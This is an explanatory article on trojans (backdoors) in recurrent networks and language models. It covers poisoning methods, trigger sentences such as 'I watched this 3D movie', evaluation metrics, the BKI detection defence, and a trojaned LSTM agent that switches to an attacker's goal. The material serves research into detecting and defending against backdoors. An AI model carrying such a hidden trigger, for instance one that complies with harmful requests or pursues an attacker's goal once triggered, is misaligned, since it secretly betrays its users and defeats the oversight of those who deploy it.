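# Trojans in recurrent and language models: hidden trigger words, how they are tested, and how they compare with image trojans

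## What a trojan is and how sequence models read text

A trojan, often called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone trains or writes into a machine-learning model and that a trigger activates. The attacker chooses the trigger pattern, which in text may be a rare word, a whole sentence, or a command token (a short, usually odd-looking string placed in the input). Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the trojan. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first published example was an image classifier in 2017. By 2019 researchers were planting trojans in small recurrent networks that process text, and they have since planted them in large language models.

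Formally, a trojan is a conditional rule. Write $x$ for the input text, $y$ for the output and $t$ for the trigger. A trojaned model has one probability distribution over outputs when $t$ is in the input and another when it is not:

$$
p_{\text{trojaned}}(y \mid x) \approx
\begin{cases}
p_{\text{attack}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } t \\
p_{\text{clean}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}
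\end{cases}
$$

Here $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the output an untampered model would give, and $p_{\text{attack}}$ is the output the attacker wants. The two sides are only approximately equal because training never quite reaches this ideal, and much of the research concerns how close it gets.

*A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) uses a spam filter as one example of the threat. The filter classifies each message as spam or legitimate. Suppose it gives an advert for counterfeit watches a 98% probability of being spam, but when the attacker adds one particular sentence to the advert, the probability falls to 1%. The filter still sends everyone else's spam to the junk folder, so its owner sees nothing wrong.

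A language model's output is a continuation of the text, so an attacker has more behaviors to choose from. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained some models to produce gibberish after the trigger, others to switch from English to German, and others to comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. Most triggers are fixed words or sentences, but Cui, Yuan and colleagues, in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, list attacks in which the trigger is a grammatical structure or a literary style, so no single word reveals it.

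### From words to numbers

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, but an unusual string may become several. The model stores a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Each row is a list of perhaps a hundred or several thousand numbers, called the token's embedding. Dai and Chen's classifier used 100 numbers per word. Training adjusts the rows so that words with similar uses end up with similar numbers. One reason attackers like rare words is that they can change a rare word's row with little effect on how the model handles ordinary text.

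A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, takes in the embeddings one at a time, in order. It is a kind of recurrent network, meaning that it carries a state forward from each step to the next. The simplest recurrent networks lose track of anything outside the immediate past, a weakness that Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, describe as exponential forgetting. The LSTM, which dates from 1997, counters this with two vectors and three gates. The cell state $c_t$ is the longer memory. The hidden state $h_t$ is what the network passes on at step $t$. For a token with embedding $x_t$, one step is:

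$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are weights learned in training, and they stay the same at every step. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state is kept, from nearly all of an entry when the gate's value is near 1 to almost none when it is near 0. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much new material is added, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state.

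For example, suppose one entry of the cell state is 0.2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.8, and the new material is 0.95. The entry becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.94. If the output gate is 0.5, the corresponding entry of the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(0.94), or about 0.37. After 50 more tokens with the input gate shut, the cell state entry is still about 0.57 if the forget gate stays at 0.99, but below 0.005 if it stays at 0.9.

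These mechanisms are enough to implement a trojan. Weights that open the input gate at the trigger words and then hold the forget gate near 1 would preserve information about the trigger until the end of the text. In Dai and Chen's classifier, the last layer then turns the final hidden state into a classification. The attacker does not have to work out these weights by hand, because training adjusts the weights to reproduce the labels in the data. If the trigger predicts the label, training will tend to find weights that use it.

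Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, have no state that passes from word to word in this way. At each position $t$ the network computes attention weights $\alpha_{tj}$, which add up to 1, over the current token and all the earlier ones, and forms the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$. It does this many times over, in parallel "heads" and successive layers. A trigger 500 tokens back is therefore one step away, and nothing has to survive 500 passes through a forget gate. (BERT, an older transformer that researchers often use for classification, attends to later tokens as well.)

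There is some direct evidence of how a trojan uses attention. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted a trojan with a trigger sentence in a BERT film-review classifier and examined attention in the last layer, at the position that feeds the final decision. In the trojaned model, nearly all the attention went to the trigger sentence. In an untampered model, inserting the same sentence changed the attention pattern little. They say only that this may be the mechanism, and their caution seems right, since attention shows where the network draws information from but not how it uses that information.

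### What the attacker can reach

Published studies assume one of three kinds of access, and results under one do not carry over automatically to another.

The weakest attacker can only supply some of the training data, while somebody else chooses the network and trains it. In the spam case, the attacker would put the trigger into some spam messages, label them legitimate, and get them into the training set, which is called poisoning. Dai and Chen assume only this ability, as do Souly and colleagues, who argue that the assumption is realistic for language models because developers take so much training text from the public web. Data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use, often comes from outside contractors. An attacker might infiltrate them, though Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of this is less well studied. Sometimes the attacker cannot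 choose the labels either. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning and says that it typically takes more poisoned examples.

NIST reports that around 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious emails would get through. NIST mentions no trigger, so this was probably ordinary poisoning, which shifts a model's judgement in general.

An attacker who controls training can do more. Yang, Iyer and colleagues imagine a contractor who trains models for clients on a cloud platform. This attacker sees the whole dataset and can change the training objective. Ordinary training settings are useful to an attacker too. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024), the attacker also picks the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

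The remaining route is to release altered weights, for instance on a site where people share models. The attacker may have trained the trojan in, or edited the weights directly without a poisoned dataset. Cui and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the attacker releases a general-purpose pretrained model, the victim will fine-tune it for a task the attacker does not know, and the trojan has to survive that fine-tuning. If the attacker releases a model already fine-tuned for a task, the victim may use it without further training. In practice this route overlaps with control of training, since whoever trains a model can usually publish it too.

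Defenders also differ in what they can access. Someone who trained a model on poisoned data can search that data for suspicious examples, but someone who downloads a finished model often has only the weights. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, concentrated on the second situation because many organisations get their models from third parties and have little or no view of the training, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. They also describe a rarer kind of attack that changes the network's architecture and leaves the data and weights alone.

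An attacker must both plant the trojan and get its trigger into the model's input. Delivering the trigger is easy for a spammer, who writes the message. It is harder if the target is a company's internal assistant, where the trigger would have to come from an employee or a document.

### Trojans, adversarial examples and natural trojans

Trojans differ from adversarial examples, though people often confuse the two. A trojan's trigger is expected to work only on models that somebody has tampered with. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has adjusted until a finished, unaltered model gets it wrong. It exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training, and the same input will often fool other models too.

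In practice, a trojan and an adversarial weakness can look alike in a model's behavior. Researchers have found universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that cause errors across many different inputs, and an untampered model with such a weakness would satisfy the formula for a trojan given above. Reese and colleagues report that this was a persistent problem in TrojAI. The teams that built its test models made them as accurate and as robust to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that detectors would have to find trojans rather than ordinary mistakes, but false alarms were still a major issue.

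They also describe natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a model picks up from its data with no attacker involved, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. A film-review classifier might come to treat a well-loved director's name as evidence that a review is positive. NIST cites Khaddaj and colleagues, who found that, without further assumptions about the attack, a trojan is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data. So the definition has to include the model's history as well as its behaviour, which makes it hard to apply for anyone who has only the model.

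### Four measures and a control

Nearly every experiment on trojans reports some of the following four fractions. In them, $F$ is the model's decision, $y_T$ is the answer the attacker wants, and $A(x,t)$ is the text $x$ with the trigger $t$ inserted, a notation from *BadNL* (2020).

**Attack success rate** is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted:

$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of test inputs with } y \neq y_T \text{ and } F(A(x,t)) = y_T}{\text{number of test inputs with } y \neq y_T}
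$$

The condition $y \neq y_T$ excludes inputs whose correct label is already the attacker's target. *BITE* (2022) and *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) both state this condition explicitly.

**Clean accuracy** is the fraction of ordinary test inputs that a model answers correctly. If it falls well below that of an untampered model, the owner may become suspicious.

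**Poisoning rate** is the number of poisoned training examples divided by the number of all training examples. Some authors divide by the clean examples only, as in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020). If 100 poisoned messages are added to 10,000 clean ones, the two methods give nearly the same rate, 0.99% and 1%, but if 5,000 are added, they give 33% and 50%. For language models, Souly and colleagues also report the poison as a share of training tokens rather than examples.

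**False trigger rate** is the share of tested inputs without the true trigger on which the hidden behaviour still appears. The hard test uses inputs containing text similar to the trigger. Yang, Lin and colleagues inserted fragments of their trigger sentence, such as "I have watched this movie with my friends", into reviews whose correct label was not the attacker's. Three fragments set off the trojan on 94.41%, 92.65% and 39.59% of reviews. Ordinary reviewers write such phrases, so a trojan like this would soon be noticed. Souly and colleagues report the complement, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. Their "clean accuracy" for the German-switching trojan is also related to the false trigger rate, since it measures how often the model stays in English without the trigger, not how often its answers are right.

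For example, a hypothetical spam filter has a training set of 10,000 messages, of which 100 are poisoned, so the poisoning rate is 1%. The test set has 500 spam messages and 500 legitimate ones. The tester also trains a second filter in the same way but without the poison, and runs the same tests on both.

| Test | Trojaned filter | Untampered filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on 1,000 ordinary messages | 960 (96.0%) | 965 (96.5%) |
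| Passes spam containing the trigger, of 500 | 470 (94%) | 40 (8%) |
| Passes spam containing a similar phrase, of 500 | 60 (12%) | 30 (6%) |

The attack success rate is 94%, but 8% of this spam would have got through without a trojan, perhaps because the added words make a message look more innocent. The tampering accounts for the remaining 86 percentage points. Likewise, half of the 12% false trigger rate is ordinary error. The example also shows why the attack success rate must exclude legitimate messages. If the untampered filter passes 485 of them, a tester who put the trigger into all 1,000 messages would measure an attack success rate of (40 + 485) / 1,000, or 52.5%, for a filter that has no trojan.

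The right-hand column is the control that published results often lack, and it sometimes shows that the trojan explains little of an attack's apparent success. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained models in pairs, one on clean and one on poisoned data, and ran both on the same triggered inputs. With a simple inserted trigger, BERT gave the attacker's answer on 100% of film-review sentences after poisoning and 8.92% without it, so the trojan caused most of the effect. When the trigger was a grammatical structure, a poisoned LSTM gave the attacker's answer 93.08% of the time, but the clean LSTM already did so 47.59% of the time. When the attack rewrote posts from a hate-speech dataset in the style of poetry, the rates for BERT were 90.04% with poisoning and 88.55% without, so the trojan added only about 1.5 percentage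 points.

Shen and colleagues attribute the inflated figures to the rewriting. A paraphrase can be so unlike the training data that any model misclassifies it, or it can change the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct. They propose replacing the raw success rate with the difference between the attack's success rates on trojaned and untampered models. The size of this correction does not depend on the type of trigger alone. On a dataset of offensive language, the grammatical trigger made an untampered LSTM output the attacker's label only 5.34% of the time.

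Souly and colleagues' trojan makes a language model produce gibberish, so there is no label to check. They instead compare the perplexity of the model's continuations with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. This comparison shows that the trigger matters, but not quite that the poison is the reason, since an odd string might also disrupt an untampered model's output. Their weaker attacks largely rule out this explanation, because they saw no successful attack with only 100 poisoned documents in training.

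Dai and Chen also trained an untampered LSTM and reported its accuracy, 84.5%, but not its attack success rate. That rate was probably far below the 95% or more that their best attacks reached. Yang, Lin and colleagues inserted a very similar neutral sentence into reviews from the same collection, and their untampered BERT gave the attacker's answer on 6.21% of them, compared with 95.97% for their trojaned BERT. Dai and Chen's untampered LSTM would likely score higher than 6%, because it misjudges about 15% of ordinary reviews.

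## A film-review classifier that obeys a trigger sentence (2019)

Dai and Chen, at Shanghai University, planted a trojan in a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger is an innocuous sentence about having watched a 3D film. When it appears in a negative review, the classifier usually labels the review positive.

The data were 20,000 reviews from the film website IMDB, each under 500 words. Half were for training and half for testing, each with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The network was a bidirectional LSTM, which combines one LSTM that reads the review forwards with another that reads it backwards.

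To poison the training set, Dai and Chen picked between 50 and 500 of its negative reviews at random. They inserted the trigger sentence at a random point in each, changed the label to positive, and added the altered reviews to the training data. The trigger could land in the middle of a sentence, as in "loosely constructed I watched this 3D movie last weekend script". Anyone reading that review would notice something odd, so the attack relies on nobody checking the training data closely. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker can put the trigger between two sentences, where it reads naturally.

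### Why training links the sentence to the label

A classifier learns by reducing a penalty, usually the cross-entropy loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to the label in the data. Suppose partway through training the network assigns a probability of 0.95 to the label of a typical clean review, for a loss of 0.05. A poisoned review still reads like a complaint, so the network might assign a probability of 0.05 to its "positive" label, for a loss of 3.0. Training corrects the network's output in proportion to $1 - p$, so the correction is 19 times larger for the poisoned review.

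The trigger sentence is the only thing all the poisoned reviews share that reliably goes with the changed label, so the network can reduce this loss on all of them at once by learning to respond to it, rather than memorising each review separately. Doing so barely raises the loss on clean reviews, because few if any contain the sentence. Dai and Chen describe adding the poisoned reviews to the original training set, so the network apparently also saw the same reviews without the trigger and with their true labels. Only the trigger can explain the different labels within such a pair, because the rest of the text is identical.

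The random position matters because the attacker wants to place the trigger wherever it fits. If it had always opened the review, the network could have learned to respond to it only there. This is a reasonable expectation, but Dai and Chen did not test it by training a fixed-position version. The architecture probably helps too, because an LSTM applies the same weights at every step. One of the two LSTMs also reads backwards, so a trigger in a 500-word review is never more than about 250 steps from the end of one of the passes.

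### Success by trigger length and poisoning rate

Dai and Chen tried triggers of five, ten and fifteen words. The shortest was "I watched this 3D movie". The ten-word trigger added that the writer had gone with friends last Friday, and the fifteen-word trigger also mentioned the best cinema nearby. They tested each trigger in 300 reviews and repeated every setting five times. The table gives the average attack success rates.

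| Poisoned reviews (poisoning rate) | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.52% | 72.59% | 78.44% |
| 100 (1%) | 81.96% | 90.29% | 95.47% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.76% | 98.15% | 98.32% |
| 300 (3%) | 99.27% | 99.07% | 99.73% |
| 400 (4%) | 99.53% | 99.53% | 99.73% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.60% | 99.73% | 99.40% |

The journal version of Dai and Chen's paper, which has Yufeng Li as a third author, reports a success rate of around 96% at 1% poisoning. Clean accuracy was 84.50% for the untampered classifier and between 83.49% and 84.43% for the trojaned ones, and it did not tend to fall as the poisoning rate rose.

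With 300 test reviews, chance can shift a success rate of about 82% by roughly four percentage points either way. At 1% poisoning, the gaps of 8 and 14 points between the shortest trigger and the others are therefore probably real. At 3% poisoning and above, the triggers differ by little more than a point at most, which is too little to be meaningful.

Dai and Chen conclude that a longer trigger raises the success rate. The top rows of the table fit that conclusion, but their three trigger sentences also differ in content. Four of the five words in the shortest are very common in film reviews, and many genuine negative reviews must contain "I watched this movie" or something similar, which works against the false association. The longer triggers add words like "Friday" and "nearby" that are probably less common in reviews. Separating the effects of length and content would require testing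 several sentences of each length.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned reviews, because the clean training set always had 10,000 reviews. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that this distinction matters a great deal for large language models.

A later experiment by the same two researchers provides an estimate of the attack success rate missing for the untampered classifier. In *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, they planted a different trigger sentence in IMDB reviews, removed every poisoned review from the training set, and retrained. The new classifier still labeled 11.70% of the triggered negative reviews positive. If the 2019 classifier behaved similarly, ordinary mistakes account for about 12 points of each figure in the table, which hardly matters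 for the 95% rate but reduces the trojan's share of the 57.52% rate to about 46 points.

The original study used a single dataset, but later work tested similar attacks on several. In the same defence paper, Chen and Dai trojaned LSTM classifiers on four datasets with six new trigger sentences. The attacks succeeded 92.60% to 100% of the time at poisoning rates of 2% to 4%. The original trigger, "I watched this 3D movie", also became a standard one for tests. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) used it on BERT, where it succeeded at least 97.74% of the time on each of four datasets.

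Yang, Lin and colleagues tested whether a trojan in BERT with a similar trigger sentence would survive further training, which Dai and Chen had not checked. They poisoned a classifier of Amazon product reviews and then fine-tuned it on clean IMDB reviews. The trigger still worked on 96.06% of reviews.

### When part of the sentence is enough

Dai and Chen tested their attack only with complete triggers, so their success rates don't measure how often a similar remark by an honest reviewer would set off the trojan. The fragments that Yang, Lin and colleagues tried on BERT, described in the previous section, suggest that it could happen often. Their full trigger was a fourteen-word sentence about watching a film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. They tested three plain fragments and two rewordings that began "My friends have watched this movie". The rewording that ended "last weekend"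 set off the trojan on 80.31% of reviews, and the one that ended "at a nearby cinema" did so on 12.31%.

They repeated the test on four more datasets, using a trigger sentence suited to each and five fragments or rewordings of it. The average false trigger rates were 63.85% on IMDB, 55.23% on Amazon reviews and 72.02% on Yelp reviews. The rates were 88.00% and 99.23% on two collections of online comments used for detecting toxic language. The trigger for these was a bland sentence offering thoughts and comments, and "Here are my thoughts" alone activated the trojan more than 99% of the time.

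Some parts of a trigger matter much more than others. In the Amazon classifier, "I have bought it last weekend" worked on 99.89% of reviews, while "I have bought it from a store" worked on 24.80%. The attacker does not choose which words the network depends on, and may not know without testing.

The poisoned data is the likely cause. Every poisoned review contains the whole trigger sentence, so training never penalises a network for responding to only part of it. When Yang, Lin and colleagues added reviews that contained only some of the trigger words and kept their correct labels, the average false trigger rate on IMDB fell from 63.85% to 8.35%, while the full trigger still succeeded 95.66% of the time. This supports the explanation, although they also changed the training method in other ways.

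Applying these numbers to the 2019 classifier is risky because its architecture and poisoning rate are different. Yang, Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of the reviews outside the target class, or about 5% of all reviews in a balanced dataset. A lightly poisoned LSTM might respond less to fragments, or more if it depends on a single word.

An attacker might accept the false triggers because a natural sentence is harder to filter out than an odd word. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested a filter that deletes each word of a review in turn and flags the words whose removal leaves the text with the lowest perplexity. On IMDB, it caught rare-word triggers 99.96% of the time and sentence triggers 0.04% of the time. They counted a sentence as caught only if the filter flagged more than half its words, but a less strict standard would be unlikely to close such a wide gap.

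Larger models also respond to partial triggers. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned language models of two to three billion parameters on tasks such as judging film reviews, with "James Bond" as the trigger. In one model, the full name produced the attacker's answer 86.76% of the time, "James" alone 42.73% and "Bond" alone 40.76%. An unrelated pair of names, "Tom Jerry", produced it about 20% of the time, so either word of the trigger alone added a little over 20 points to the ordinary error rate. Reversing the two words cut the success rate considerably, so the model had learned something about their order.

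*BadEngram* (2026) describes a trojan in a separate memory component of a language model. This trojan similarly tolerates missing parts of its trigger. The first five tokens worked 79.75% of the time, compared with 96.60% for the full trigger, but the same tokens almost never worked in a scrambled order.

A longer trigger also seems to make the hidden behaviour less likely to appear without it, an effect the 2019 experiment was not designed to show. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports tests that put each candidate trigger into its own copy of an eight-billion-parameter model. Long phrases that resembled formatted instructions set off the behaviour about 94% to 95% of the time, and it appeared on 0% to 18% of inputs without them. With short medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse", it appeared on 28% to 29% of inputs without the phrase, even though those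 phrases were rare. The tests did not include fragments of the long phrases, however, and Yang, Lin and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger sentence can also set off the behaviour.

### Backdoor Keyword Identification

If a trojan depends on a few words of its trigger, a defender can search the training data for words with an unusual influence on the network, as Chen and Dai do in Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI). The defender needs the trained model and its training data, but not trusted clean data or knowledge of the trigger or target label.

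BKI first scores every word in every training example. Write $h_i$ for the hidden state after word $i$, $h_l$ for the final hidden state, and $h'_{l,i}$ for the final hidden state when the network reads the same text without word $i$. The score is:

$$
f(w_i) = \lVert h_i - h_{i-1} \rVert_\infty + \lVert h_l - h'_{l,i} \rVert_\infty
$$

The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ means the largest change in any single entry of the vector. The first term measures the word's immediate effect on the hidden state, and the second measures its effect by the end of the text. Chen and Dai use the largest entry because earlier research had found that trojans produce abnormal values in only a few neurons. The second term takes a lot of computation because the network has to process each text again for every word in it. The 25,000 IMDB training reviews in this experiment averaged 231 words, so BKI needs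 nearly six million extra passes, which is feasible for a small LSTM.

BKI keeps the five highest-scoring words from each example and pools them, with separate records for each label. For a word that came from $m$ examples with the same label and had an average score of $\bar{f}$, it then computes a ranking score $g$:

$$
g = \bar{f} \, \log_{10}(m) \, \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{n^2}{100\,m}\right)
$$

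where $n$ is the number of training examples. The word with the highest $g$ is the suspect. BKI deletes every example that has this word among its top five, and the defender trains a new model on the rest.

The logarithms lower the ranking of words that appear too rarely or too often. With 25,000 examples, their product is about 11 for a word found in 500 reviews and about 2 for a word found in two, so the rarer word would need an average score more than five times as high to outrank a trigger word found in 500. Common words are penalized only mildly, because a word found in 10,000 reviews also gets about 11. In practice, separating a trigger word from a common one must depend mostly on the average score.

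Chen and Dai found that a trojan often depends on a few words of its trigger. With the trigger "time flies like an arrow", "flies" and "arrow" scored highly and the other words had little influence. BKI picked out "flies" on three datasets and "arrow" on the fourth.

They tested six trigger sentences on each of four datasets, which made 24 poisoned training sets. The datasets were IMDB film reviews, DBpedia encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, posts from 20 newsgroups, and Reuters news stories in five categories. The table gives the range over the six triggers.

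| Dataset | Poisoned examples removed | Share of removed examples that were poisoned | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 98.00–100% | 90.42–99.60% | 98.00–99.80% | 9.70–14.70% |
| DBpedia | 97.50–100% | 98.93–100% | 97.40–100% | 0.00–2.10% |
| 20 newsgroups | 91.78–99.78% | 99.55–100% | 92.60–96.50% | 1.00–2.50% |
| Reuters | 95.00–100% | 99.23–100% | 97.50–99.90% | 0.30–11.68% |

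The retrained IMDB classifiers probably contain little or no trojan, even though their figures look the worst. Those figures are close to the 11.70% that remained when BKI had removed every poisoned review, and a classifier with two possible answers will give the attacker's answer by mistake more often than one with 14 or 20. The 11.68% on Reuters is harder to interpret. The trigger was "bind the sack before it be full" and the target category was grain. An untampered classifier might make that connection too, but Chen and Dai did not test one on the triggered stories.

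BKI cannot identify a dataset as clean, because some word always ranks first. On unpoisoned data, it deleted from 0.92% of examples (IMDB) to 6.91% (DBpedia). Accuracy after retraining fell by less than one point on three datasets and by about three points on the newsgroup posts, from 81.63% to 78.55%. A defender who suspects poisoning might well accept these losses, but routinely applying BKI to every dataset would often remove data and reduce accuracy with no benefit.

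Chen and Dai also assume that the attacker has planted only one trojan. BKI acts on a single top-ranked word, so examples carrying a second, unrelated trigger would mostly stay in the training set. A defender could run BKI again, but would not know when to stop. Chen and Dai did not test poisoning rates below 2%, although their earlier attack had reached a 95.47% success rate at 1%.

The method needs a trigger that repeats the same words across poisoned examples. Shen and colleagues write that it fails when the trigger is a literary style or a grammatical structure, because the poisoned texts then need not share any particular word.

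BKI also performed poorly, though in a different way, on a much larger model. *BadJudge* (2025), which studies trojans in language models that grade other models' answers, adapted BKI to a seven-billion-parameter transformer and used it to flag suspicious inputs, not to clean the training data. It caught none of the inputs with rare-word triggers, which should suit it best, and none with style triggers. It caught 52.5% of those with grammatical triggers, contrary to what Shen and colleagues would predict, and wrongly flagged 20% of inputs that had no trigger. The change of task may have contributed to these results, as well as the change of architecture. BKI's original score depends on an LSTM's hidden state, and a transformer has no equivalent.

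## An LSTM agent that remembers a trigger it saw once (2019)

Yang, Iyer and colleagues at GE Research planted a trojan in an LSTM that makes dozens of decisions in a row, whereas Dai and Chen's classifier makes one decision after reading the whole review. The LSTM steers an agent, a program that chooses actions, across a grid of squares. An orange patch appears in the agent's view for one time step and never again, but from then on the agent heads for a destination the attacker chose.

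The agent starts at the bottom of the grid. The user wants it to reach the top right, while the attacker wants it to go to the top left. The grid has holes in random places, and the agent fails if it falls into one. It sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it, so it has to remember past observations and moves to find its way. A user would therefore expect the agent to have a memory, and the attacker can hide the trojan there.

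### Why the trojan needs a memory

One early image trojan made a traffic-sign classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign had a sticker on it. If the next image had no sticker, the classifier read it correctly. A network with no memory has to work this way, because its output depends only on the current input, so a trigger in an earlier input can't affect it.

Yang and colleagues get around this by treating "has the trigger appeared yet?" as a hidden fact that the agent must keep track of. Write $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action, and $m_t$ for a memory that is 0 at the start. The trojaned agent should follow this rule:

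$$
m_t =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } o_t \text{ contains the trigger or } m_{t-1} = 1 \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
\qquad
a_t \sim
\begin{cases}
\pi_{\text{adv}} & \text{if } m_t = 1 \\
\pi_{\text{usr}} & \text{if } m_t = 0
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\pi_{\text{usr}}$ is the policy that serves the user, and $\pi_{\text{adv}}$ the one that serves the attacker. Once $m_t$ becomes 1, it stays 1. The LSTM has no entry reserved for $m_t$, so it has to learn to store $m_t$ somewhere in the cell state while using the rest of the state to keep track of the walk.

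A brief trigger is harder to notice than one that has to stay in view. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose behaviour changes permanently after a single frame of sensor data. They also suggest that an attacker could delay the change or reverse it with a second trigger, but they demonstrate neither.

### Success with and without the trigger

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with numerical rewards. An agent earned 1 for reaching the correct destination and −1 for falling into a hole or reaching the wrong destination. The user's destination was correct in episodes without the trigger. In the other episodes, the trigger appeared at a random moment and made the attacker's destination the correct one. The trojaned agents took longer to train, but Yang and colleagues planted the trojan in most of the network configurations they tried.

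They picked one trojaned agent and one untampered agent to compare more closely. Both had two LSTM layers, of 64 and 32 units, and were trained on 17 by 17 grids with 30 holes. Each made 1,000 attempts in every test setting. For the training configuration without the trigger, the paper reports success rates of 94.8% and 93.4% but attributes both to the trojaned agent. One must belong to the untampered agent, probably the 94.8%, since the paper's tables list that agent first. The mix-up matters little because a 1.4-point gap could easily arise by chance with 1,000 attempts per agent.

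The table shows some of the results on other grids. Success with the trigger means reaching the attacker's destination.

| Grid | Holes | Untampered agent, no trigger | Trojaned agent, no trigger | Trojaned agent, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11 × 11 | 22 | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| 15 × 15 | 15 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| 19 × 19 | 38 | 95.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
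| 23 × 23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

The trojan works well on grids close to the training size but fails in different ways on the smallest and largest grids. On the smallest grid with holes, the agent often fails to respond properly to the trigger. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent's walk is too short for the LSTM's cell state to settle into its new values.

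On the largest grid, the agent reaches the user's destination only 79.5% of the time without the trigger, but it reaches the attacker's destination 99.6% of the time with the trigger. The agent can evidently avoid the holes, so most of its failures without the trigger are probably trips to the wrong destination. The published figures do not separate these trips from falls.

Small differences between the two agents mean little, because the comparison involves only one of each. On the 11 by 11 grid the trojaned agent beat the untampered one by eight points, which is unlikely to be a benefit of the trojan. As a control for the trigger, Yang and colleagues also showed the patch to the untampered agent. It still went to the user's destination, although they give no success rate.

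### The cells that hold the goal

Yang and colleagues recorded the hidden and cell states of both agents to find where the network stored the memory of the trigger. They ran each agent 350 times without the trigger and 350 times with it, always presented at step 12, on 27 by 27 grids with about 90 to 100 holes.

In both agents, some units reacted strongly to the trigger and soon returned to their normal range, while others barely reacted. Only the trojaned agent had units that left their normal range and stayed outside it for a long time, as we would expect if they stored $m_t$.

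The recordings alone cannot prove that these units control the goal. After the trigger, the trojaned agent walks towards a different corner and sees different squares, so a unit might stay changed only because the route has changed. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the values of some of these units by hand during a walk. The agent still avoided holes, but its destination switched from the user's to the attacker's and back.

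This is the study's strongest evidence about how the trojan works, because it shows that changing the units changes the goal. It also suggests that the network stores the goal separately from the skill of reaching it. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in other trojaned agents, and they conjecture that an LSTM keeps such long-term information in very few cells. They do not report how many units they altered or how often the switch worked.

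### The wrong goal with no trigger

The 0% in the table comes from an empty 23 by 23 grid, where the trojaned agent walked to the attacker's destination although no trigger had appeared. With no holes to vary between attempts, all 1,000 were identical, so the 0% represents a single failure and each 100% in that row a single success. In the recordings, the goal-holding units jump at around step 24, as if the agent had just seen the patch.

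Yang and colleagues call this an unintentional trigger. The agent had never trained on this configuration, and most of the other cases they found also came from grids quite unlike those used in training. On a 17 by 17 grid with 30 holes, about a tenth of the squares are holes, so the agent would rarely have walked 20 steps there without seeing one. The opposite error also occurred in one run with the trigger, when the units fell back at about step 20 and the agent did not reach the attacker's destination. Yang and colleagues suspect that the input gate suddenly opens, which would overwrite the stored goal, or that the forget gate suddenly drops, which would erase it.

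These errors differ from the false triggers that Yang, Lin and colleagues found in text, where fragments of the trigger sentence set off the trojan. In the grid, a series of ordinary observations set off the trojan without containing any part of the trigger. Each error also does more harm because it persists. A trojan without memory might recover after one wrong decision, but this agent can stay wrong for the rest of the walk. Longer walks give it more chances to go wrong. If the goal had a 0.5% chance of flipping at each step, it would flip at least once in about 18% of 40-step walks. This may partly explain the poor result on the largest grid.

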